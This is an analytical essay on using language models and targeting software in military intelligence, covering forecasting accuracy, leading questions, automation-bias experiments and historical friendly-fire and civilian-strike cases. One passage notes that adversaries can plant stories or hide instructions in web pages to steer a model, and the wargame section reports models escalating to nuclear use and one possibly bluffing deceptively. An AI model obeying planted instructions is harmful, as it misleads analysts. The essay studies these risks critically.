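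The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the attack. Officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its report. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the congressional elections on 3 November, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after the report is completed, so it could delay the deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

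## Language models asked to judge an adversary

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These are meant to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

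The KGB's model produced a score that its readers had to interpret. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also provides the interpretation. If an officer asks whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an invasion, the program selects some of the available reports, summarizes them and argues for a conclusion. Each step can introduce an error, and the text doesn't show which reports the program left out.

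Developers can calculate an image detector's recall by comparing its output with labelled pictures, but a language model's statement that "the evidence points to an imminent attack" comes with no such figure. The output may include a 70% probability of attack, but that number means little until someone has tested the model's calibration.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Language models can already draft reports. Verified intelligence also requires traceable sources, calibrated confidence, open treatment of disagreements between sources and human review. The survey found no study in which a system met all four requirements. One system it covers had a citation accuracy of 96%. If a report has 50 citations and each has an independent 96% chance of being correct,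 two will be wrong on average, and the chance that all are correct is about 13%. Even a correct citation shows only that the source contains the claim, which may still be false.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot by the standards that US intelligence agencies use for their analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the programs struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and distinguish facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at considering alternatives, explaining implications and arguing clearly. Readers who assume that a clearly argued report is carefully sourced would therefore trust the programs' reports too much.

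Boyce (2026) reports that panels of military and civilian faculty at the US Army War College gave four commercial models the college's capstone assessment, and that no examiner failed any of them. This impressive result is consistent with the good marks for argument. But examiners can judge whether an answer is well informed and well reasoned without knowing what a foreign government has secretly decided.

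### Wrong facts, leading questions and planted articles

A model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, so an invented troop figure can look just like a real one. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, tested whether models could tell if a claim was faithful to its source. Choosing among six categories of truthfulness, the models were right 48–54% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and a model could pick the wrong category yet still recognise that a claim was faulty. The researchers tested basic configurations and suggest that newer reasoning models might do better. Intercepted calls may be harder for models to judge than policy reports, because the reports are written to be understood, while callers may suspect that someone is listening.

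Performance also seems to depend on the type of question. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three stages of the work of analysts who study hackers: sorting incoming reports, searching further and drafting an assessment. The survey of open-source intelligence describes a test with the same three stages. The models could produce structured drafts in the first two, but none wrote an acceptable report when asked to work out who was behind a complex attack.

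A leading question can distort a model's answer even if every fact in the answer is correct. An officer who asks for evidence that a state is preparing to attack, for example, is asking for only one side of the evidence. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the models learn to agree.

Suppose an officer thinks the chance of an attack is 1% and asks a model whether one is coming. Suppose also that when the question implies an attack, the model predicts one in 90% of the cases where an attack is coming and 80% of the cases where none is. Its prediction should then raise the officer's estimate only to 1.1%. If a neutral question leads the model to predict an attack in 70% of the cases where one is coming and 10% of the cases where none is, the same prediction should raise the estimate to 6.6%. The leading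 question catches more attacks, but the model's prediction of an attack is much weaker evidence. The officer can partly guard against this by asking separately for the best case that the movements are an exercise. If that answer is equally persuasive, the first one was weak evidence.

Even neutral questions can produce different answers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, cite wargame research in which prompts that were similar in meaning but worded differently led to inconsistent recommendations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites a study that found that the framing of international tensions varied by language and model. An analyst who asks once sees only one of the answers the model might have given. Asking the question in ten ways would show whether the answer is stable, but ten matching answers could still share a mistake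 because they come from the same training data.

An adversary can manipulate a language model by planting material in the open sources it uses. Dover warns in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that even the most sophisticated systems are "highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries". An enemy could publish a false story on twenty websites, and a model that searches the web might present them as twenty independent sources. The enemy could also hide instructions in a web page for the model to ignore other evidence. In either case, the resulting report could cite its sources accurately and still be misleading.

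One possible defence is to check each source's track record. Preseen, a forecasting company, is trying to score news pundits this way, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That should help against careless sources, but a patient deceiver could publish accurate minor stories for years and then use that reputation to make one important lie credible.

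### Advice is not a forecast

Much of the research on language models in international crises measures what the models recommend, which is a poor guide to what they predict an opponent will do.

Suppose a government is considering a first strike because it thinks the enemy will attack with probability p. Let M be the extra cost of waiting if the enemy does attack, and W the cost of striking an enemy who would not have attacked. Striking has the lower expected cost if

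pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (M + W)

An adviser who considers the two mistakes equally bad will recommend a strike when p is above 50%. One who considers an unnecessary war nine times as bad as the other mistake will wait until p is above 90%. If both put p at 60%, the first will recommend a strike and the second will not, even though they agree about the enemy.

The first studies, in 2024, raised alarm about the advice language models give. Payne (2026) summarises two of them in *AI Arms and Influence*. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents,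 which is a weakness in judging the enemy as well as in giving advice. Other early work, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that using AI in a wargame did not necessarily lead to escalation.

Jensen and colleagues replaced long simulations with short questions that are easier to repeat. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Inserting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions, which the team put to seven models. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area.

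Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These models are now old, but the method has a limit that newer models would not remove. The researchers state that the benchmark has no ground truth, because experts can disagree about the right policy. The border question is also not about whether the other side will fight. More cautious advice to Russia could reflect a forecast about Russia's opponents, a different view of the harms, or a pattern in the training text.

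### Forecasting an opponent in simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's experiment, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time.

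The actions ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The players saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number, such as 450 for limited nuclear use, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. He could therefore measure how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average error of its forecasts, in points | Average direction of the error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
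|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% | 79% |

Of the models, Claude made the most accurate forecasts and used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games. Its forecasts were almost unbiased, though someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it overestimated the threat. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

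An average error can hide the most important misses. A forecaster that is exactly right for 19 turns and then 900 points too low on the 20th has an average error of 45 points, which is lower than that of any of the three models. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve, so it predicted a nuclear demonstration, worth 250 points. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic strikes, worth 850, and won.

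Gemini made a similar mistake against GPT-5.2, whose threats had exceeded its actions for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an extended nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but it gave this possibility too little weight and forecast only a threat. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 built up its reputation on purpose, but a human enemy could.

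The games made judging the opponent easier than it is in reality. Each player received an accurate list of the opponent's recent signals and actions, which no intelligence service can count on. The opponent was also another language model, perhaps trained on much the same text, so good forecasts may not carry over to a human government. In one scenario, players read that there was credible evidence of an imminent nuclear strike and that the side that struck first would probably survive. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by turn 4. The scenario can't show whether a model would question a false warning, because it presented the warning as reliable and rewarded players for acting on it.

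### The record on real events

The best evidence in favour of language models comes from forecasts of real events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. A program can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when forecasters submit their probabilities.

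These systems are usually general-purpose models inside a program that guides their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes trying one from the company FutureSearch. Within two minutes it had started three sub-searches and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability with its reasons.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that comparison, judged that AI systems had probably caught up. Some experts had expected slower progress. In February,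 Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Tournament ranks can mislead when most entrants hardly compete. An entry based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, but everyone who beat it was among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it also came 33rd in that group. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the recent successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

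Metaculus also ran a spring tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, in which the professionals still outscored the bots. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. That range is narrower than a typical interval, so the order of those ten could be largely luck.

Even with these cautions, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the forecasts as guesswork. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, argues that their main advantage is the ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies. In one case, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Looking up how often blood drives take place in peacetime might have helped KGB headquarters.

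### Why secret intentions are harder to forecast

Some questions about an adversary eventually have a public answer, such as whether it will invade by a certain date. A forecaster can answer these well without knowing what the adversary's leaders think, and success on similar questions in forecasting tournaments is relevant evidence of that ability. But a government often has to act before the date arrives, and if its action changes the outcome, it may be impossible to check the forecast.

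The relevant evidence may also be secret. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, explains in *AI and Expertise* that policymakers rely on intelligence services because they can't sit in on another country's deliberations. Services recruit people who can. A model that reads every public document faster than any analyst still lacks access to those deliberations. If it were also given the secret reports, it would have to judge which informants were reliable. A state planning a surprise attack also tries to make the public evidence misleading, unlike an electoral commission, which publishes its results so that people will know them.

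A forecaster can also have a good average score without warning of an attack. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of an attack in each of 200 months, and one attack occurs. If it gives 1% every month, its Brier score is 0.005, which looks excellent, but it never warns of the attack. A second forecaster gives 60% for the month of the attack and for five quiet months, and 1% for the rest. Its score is 0.0099, almost twice as bad, though many governments would prefer its warnings.

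Officials also need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely an attack would be if they moved missiles closer to the border. About a year before an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at this task.

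### A test on closed cases

An intelligence service could use its own files to test whether the skill carries over. It would pick past warnings for which captured documents, defectors or opened archives later established what the foreign leaders had decided, then give a model only the evidence available at the time.

Famous cases would be useless for testing how well a language model judges an adversary, because the outcomes are already in its training data. Those data include, for example, the fact that no war followed NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise. Forecasting companies re-run their systems on snapshots of past data, but this is a fair test only if the outcome came after the model's training data ended or never became public.

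*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prepare such files. The researchers took 988 cases from research papers, financial analyses, accident investigations and similar documents, and used AI agents to remove the conclusions while keeping the facts. Another agent checked whether the remaining text gave away the answer. Human experts reviewed 60 cases and passed 92%. The researchers then asked 15 models for explanations worth investigating. Explanations from three of the models ranked above those drawn from the experts' own documents, which suggests models can help analysts think of alternatives. But another language model did the judging, and it rated how well grounded and useful the explanations were, not whether they proved true. None of the cases concerned an adversary's intentions.

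*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM* (2026) describes an exercise closer to intelligence work, in which models read ten documents and propose hypotheses about possible terrorist activity. The exercise uses an answer key to compare the models with untrained people. A test for real use would need many more documents and a comparison with experienced analysts.

The service should ask the model for a probability and for advice separately. It should word each question neutrally, then in ways that presume an attack or an exercise, and add false reports to some copies of the file. Comparing the answers across these versions would provide part of the evidence on whether the model meets the intelligence agencies' standards of objectivity and traceable sourcing. The US Air Force's 55th Wing has asked how anyone could verify that a model meets those standards, according to Air University's *Measuring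 LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

The hardest problem is still the small number of cases. Suppose the service finds 20 files in which an attack was coming and 20 in which none was, and the model detects 16 of the attacks and raises two false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If one warning file in 100 precedes an attack, and recall is 80%, the model's precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The service could narrow that range by adding several hundred files with no attack, which are plentiful, but it would have far more trouble finding more attacks.

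## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Both the IDF and CENTCOM have answered doubts about their software by saying that people make the final decision. Human review protects civilians only if the reviewers notice when the software is wrong.

A reviewer needs independent evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse a target. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name lacked the time, and the people who reviewed the school in Minab lacked an accurate record. Reviewers also need to find out which past approvals were mistakes, because otherwise they can approve bad targets for years and still think they are reliable.

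### Several readers of one file

A second reviewer looks like an obvious safeguard, but much of the benefit disappears if both people read the same faulty file. Suppose that a share s of all errors lies in the file itself, where nobody who reads only the file can detect them, and that a reviewer misses any other error with probability m. After n reviewers, the share of errors that remains is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ

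Suppose all reviewers miss the same 20% of the machine's errors, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. One reviewer then misses 28% of the errors, two miss 20.8% and three miss 20.1%. An army that knew only the 28% figure, and assumed that its reviewers made independent mistakes, would expect two to miss 8% and three to miss 2%.

Having a hundred more people read the file would barely lower that number. It would fall to ten if one person obtained a new photograph of each site and found half of the file's errors that way.

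### When the machine disagrees

Researchers who study automation bias usually ask people to make a judgment, show them a machine's answer and count how often they change their minds. These experiments can also reveal the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment of this kind covered here. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds per picture, and decided whether the plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. After most answers, they received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants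 changed their answer 23% of the time.

Changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more. The differences by knowledge of AI are more informative. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the technology. But only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the 16% figure probably rests on few people.

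In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect in simulated decisions to kill. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

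In the laboratory, people reversed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the share of correct answers fell from 72% before the disagreement to 54% after it. Online, they reversed their answer 67% of the time, and the share fell from 65% to 41%.

Reversing would have made sense if the robot had been more accurate than the participants, but they had no evidence that it was. They never learned which answers were correct, and the robot had told them it could make mistakes. They seem to have assumed it was competent. The online group rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

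Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble military procedure. It tested memory, and participants could not look at the marked picture again. An analyst who has an hour to review a file could check the evidence, so the result applies best to a reviewer who has a few seconds and little evidence. The participants were also ordinary volunteers, so the study can't show how trained people behave when they are accountable for mistakes or when a superior is demanding more targets.

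### Cadets and senior officers

Results from the general public may not apply to the junior personnel who would do this job, although Horowitz and Kahn defended their sample partly by saying there was no reason to expect a difference. In 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated their test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the others 52%. When an algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of changing to the wrong answer was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

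The difference may come from the cadets' training in AI or from their skill at recognising aircraft. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more common in that time.

The same paper reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of advice. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap in automation bias, because the cadets started with more right answers that bad advice could have led them to change.

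Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions called the adviser well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the label made no real difference to the public. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the "well tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the label also led cadets to accept bad advice. In a real war, such a label is useful only to the extent that the system was tested under similar conditions.

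People may be swayed by advice about equally whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot changed their judgment, as did 48% of those with a human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much advice influenced the cadets, not whether they could catch an adviser's errors.

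Cadets in their late teens or early twenties are also not the people who approve strikes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust in an imagined AI system was 0.70 if it had the highest precision in the survey and 0.59 if its precision was moderate. They also preferred systems that kept some human control. These preferences are reasonable, but during a war, an officer who wants 95% accuracy may be unable to tell that his system achieves only 60%.

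Better software can also make its users less watchful. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system gets 10% of its nominations wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, so 5% get through. An improved system gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches one in ten, so 1.8% get through. The new system is safer, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing, and an army that still counted on the reviewer to catch half the errors would expect an error rate of 1%.

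### Patriot batteries in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar. According to Fox News, the batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. If so, two of the eleven aircraft and missiles they shot down, or 18%, were friendly.

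In one of these cases, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy projectile and an operator fired two missiles at it, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, investigated and found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as quoted in MIT Technology Review. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when a crew may have only seconds to react. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles and hundreds of friendly aircraft, so a false identification was much more likely.

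The crews had little independent evidence. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking those aircraft. Some of the operators' skills had also declined. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles at the expense of tracking everything else in the air.

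The Army had also failed to learn from earlier warnings. The Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Board had confirmed the system performed as designed. Palantir made a similar defence after Minab. Even if this defence is true, the army can still be at fault for how it used the system. An operator who follows an order to trust the software is not necessarily biased, and training him to be more sceptical won't help much unless the procedure also changes.

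The usual counterexample is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had data showing a slow, climbing plane, but the crew reported a fast, descending one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

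*What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the Navy's investigation, as the newspaper described it, found that the crew had misinterpreted the data under stress, and people who misread a display may believe they agree with it.

The computer may also have contributed to the confusion. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a less authoritative source than the investigation, says the captain asked about the plane using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. That jet was descending, and the answer he received described it instead of the plane he meant.

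Two nearby American frigates had the airliner on their own radars as level or climbing, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. But a correct reading might have come too late. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the report of a descent reached the captain after he had permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. Even without a mistaken report of a military identification signal, the plane would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe was defending the crew, but if he was right, the rule of treating an unidentified plane as hostile, which is the reverse of the rule for cases of doubt in Additional Protocol I, mattered more than the misread altitude.

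A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the aircrew in 2003 but would not have saved the passengers in 1988. A working link to other radars, and enough time to use it, could have helped in both cases.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American strike cell in Qatar tracked Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, from the air for eight hours as he drove around Kabul, and mistook him for a terrorist. A drone strike then killed him and nine other civilians.

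Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed the Kabul strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the surveillance video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in time.

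Having several people involved did not prevent the mistake. Said told reporters that the mistake was a breakdown of the whole process, "in which many people are involved" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He found the missed clues in the same data that the strike cell had used. But he had weeks to study the data, while the cell had hours, and he already knew that Ahmadi was innocent.

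The Pentagon maintained for weeks that the strike had succeeded (Michigan Public, 2021). If it had never reviewed that claim, its records would have counted the strike as a success. Said called the case "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues, however, that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. If those methods are at fault, similar mistakes in places with fewer reporters may never have been discovered.

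### Does the machine only have to beat people?

The Kabul strike supports a serious argument for military AI. People kill civilians by mistake, so an army that rejects a system for being imperfect may be choosing something worse. If the army would carry out as many strikes with or without the software, and the software would halve the number of mistaken ones, refusing it would lead to more deaths.

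Testing the argument requires comparing people who have the software with people who don't, on similar cases and with the same time and information. Someone also has to establish the facts independently for both groups. The tank-recognition figures for soldiers and Maven don't provide this comparison, because they compare soldiers alone with software alone. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

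But overall accuracy is a poor measure for strikes. Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 nominations right, and a reviewer rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones but also 90 of the right ones. The review lowers the share of correct decisions from 90% to 87%, but it also cuts wrong strikes from 100 to 40. Whether that is worth missing 90 real targets depends on what those targets would have done, but a missed target can often be attacked later.

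The comparison also has to include the number of strikes, since faster targeting can produce more wrong strikes even while the error rate falls. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that one US corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Few wars have a hundred times as many targets to strike, but even if the number of strikes grew only fivefold, an error rate of 10% would have to fall below 2% for the number of wrong strikes to fall.

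The error rate per strike is the right measure if the number of strikes doesn't depend on the software, for example because it is set by the number of enemy missile launchers. If the software leads an army to attack places it would otherwise have left alone, the extra strikes need their own justification. They might be justified if they end the war sooner and save lives overall, but that is a claim about strategy, which a low error rate would not prove.

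CENTCOM's records, as it describes them, are too poor to compare Maven's errors with those of people. The human error rate is also uncertain, because Airwars and the US military disagree widely about how many civilians American strikes have killed in Somalia. Even if a system's errors were known exactly, it could look far worse than people by the military's count and better than people by Airwars' count.

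### Helping reviewers disagree

One proposal is to show reviewers how uncertain the machine is. A general warning seems too weak, since the robot in the killing experiment told people it could be wrong and most still followed it. The cadets responded to more specific information about testing. But a specific number can mislead if it is wrong, as it was for the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program. Reviewers would need figures from tests in similar conditions, which nobody has in many wars.

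Another idea is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and killing experiments all did this, and many still switched to the machine's answer. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether committing helped a little or not at all. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or providing the machine's advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

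In targeting, a reviewer who sees only cases that software flagged already knows the machine's answer. To hide it, the army would have to mix in people or places that the software did not flag. Adding one for every flagged case would double the work, but the army would also learn how often reviewers approve a target that nobody nominated.

A red team, a group assigned to argue against a proposed decision, could counter confirmation bias. A study by Tossell and colleagues indirectly supports this. After a first recommendation changed 30 cadets' judgments, the researchers gave them the opposite recommendation, and 28 changed their judgments again. So a counterargument can weaken the influence of earlier advice. The result may also mean that people follow the most recent advice, and the researchers recommend presenting competing considerations together. A red team that reads only the original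 file can't find the errors in it, so it needs the means to collect new evidence and the power to delay a strike.

Reviewers also need practice on cases where someone already knows the machine is wrong. Working with the machine may teach them the wrong lessons. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had used a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. An army could insert false nominations into the queue, stop them before they reached a weapon and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had approved. If reviewers caught 70 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 60% to 78%. The test would have to reproduce the pressure of combat. After the Vincennes disaster, a congressional audit agency complained that the Navy's operational tests of Aegis had not done so, according to the Los Angeles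 Times' *Iran Air Incident*. Even a realistic test would measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error its designers had thought of.

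## Whether such intelligence is "objective"

The Israeli officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier was making the common argument that machines feel no anger and hold no grudges. His argument is about how software produces a claim, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how far a good way of producing claims helps show that they are true.

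### What a fixed procedure can do

Historians of science use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of replacing personal judgment with a fixed procedure. In targeting, the case for it starts from the fact that people outside an army can't tell whether an officer judged a building wisely, lazily or with prejudice. If he had to follow a written rule, they can at least check whether he did, which helps him defend his decision before a court or an ally that doesn't trust him.

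This argument does not show that the rule gives true results. Suppose two analysts read the same files and disagree about whether a building is military in 30% of them. One of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Software that applies a single rule would end the disagreement, but it might be wrong about 40% of the buildings.

A procedure can also preserve somebody's opinion. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* reports that people labelled 150,000 images by hand, in 38 categories, to train Project Maven's first models, and gives "ISIS pickup truck" as an example of a labelled object. A camera can record a pickup truck, but unless the truck carries a flag, somebody has to decide that it belongs to Islamic State. Software trained on the label repeats that person's decision each time it applies the label.

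Officers may also become less willing to correct a rule that protects them. An officer who follows the rule and hits the wrong house can cite it in his defense, but if he overrides it and a fighter escapes, he can cite only his own judgment, even if his overrides are usually right.

### Hitting a target and choosing it

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman argues that armed forces confuse a weapon's accuracy with the right choice of target. Better guidance cannot correct a wrong choice of target. She also drew this distinction when writing about air strikes in Pakistan.

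This part of the argument is sound. If half the names on a list are wrong and a missile kills the named person 99% of the time, 49.5% of strikes kill a wrongly named person. A perfect missile would raise that to 50%, though it might spare some bystanders.

Suchman finds a similar distinction in the 1980s debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for missile defence. Engineers could in principle show that a system met its specification, but this would not show that the specification suited the world in which the system would operate. Raytheon defended the Patriot by saying that it had performed as designed, which does not settle whether its specification suited the conditions it faced.

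Suchman also argues that the data leave out much of what analysts would need to recognise a mistake. Her main example is activity-based intelligence, which Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted in 2013. Long quoted a presentation in which a defence contractor said that enemies who look the same as friends become visible through their actions, and that motion is the first sign of activity. Suchman describes how analysts reduce activity to movement, which software then reduces to differences it can calculate between video frames.

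Movement data leaves out the reason for a movement from the start. Video of a man driving weapons to a farm at night may look identical to video of a man driving fertiliser there, and no amount of similar video will distinguish them. Someone who knows the farm might be able to, so an army may be able to fill this gap, but only with information from outside its movement data.

Suchman traces this way of thinking to anti-aircraft systems, which linked perception, decision and action in a loop. To hit a plane, a gun crew has to predict where it will be when the shell arrives, and for that purpose they can treat the pilot as just the source of a flight path. This simplification does little harm when the crew already knows the plane is hostile and can see within seconds whether they hit it. It is much riskier when movement is also used as evidence of hostility, because correctly predicting where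 someone will go doesn't show whose side he is on.

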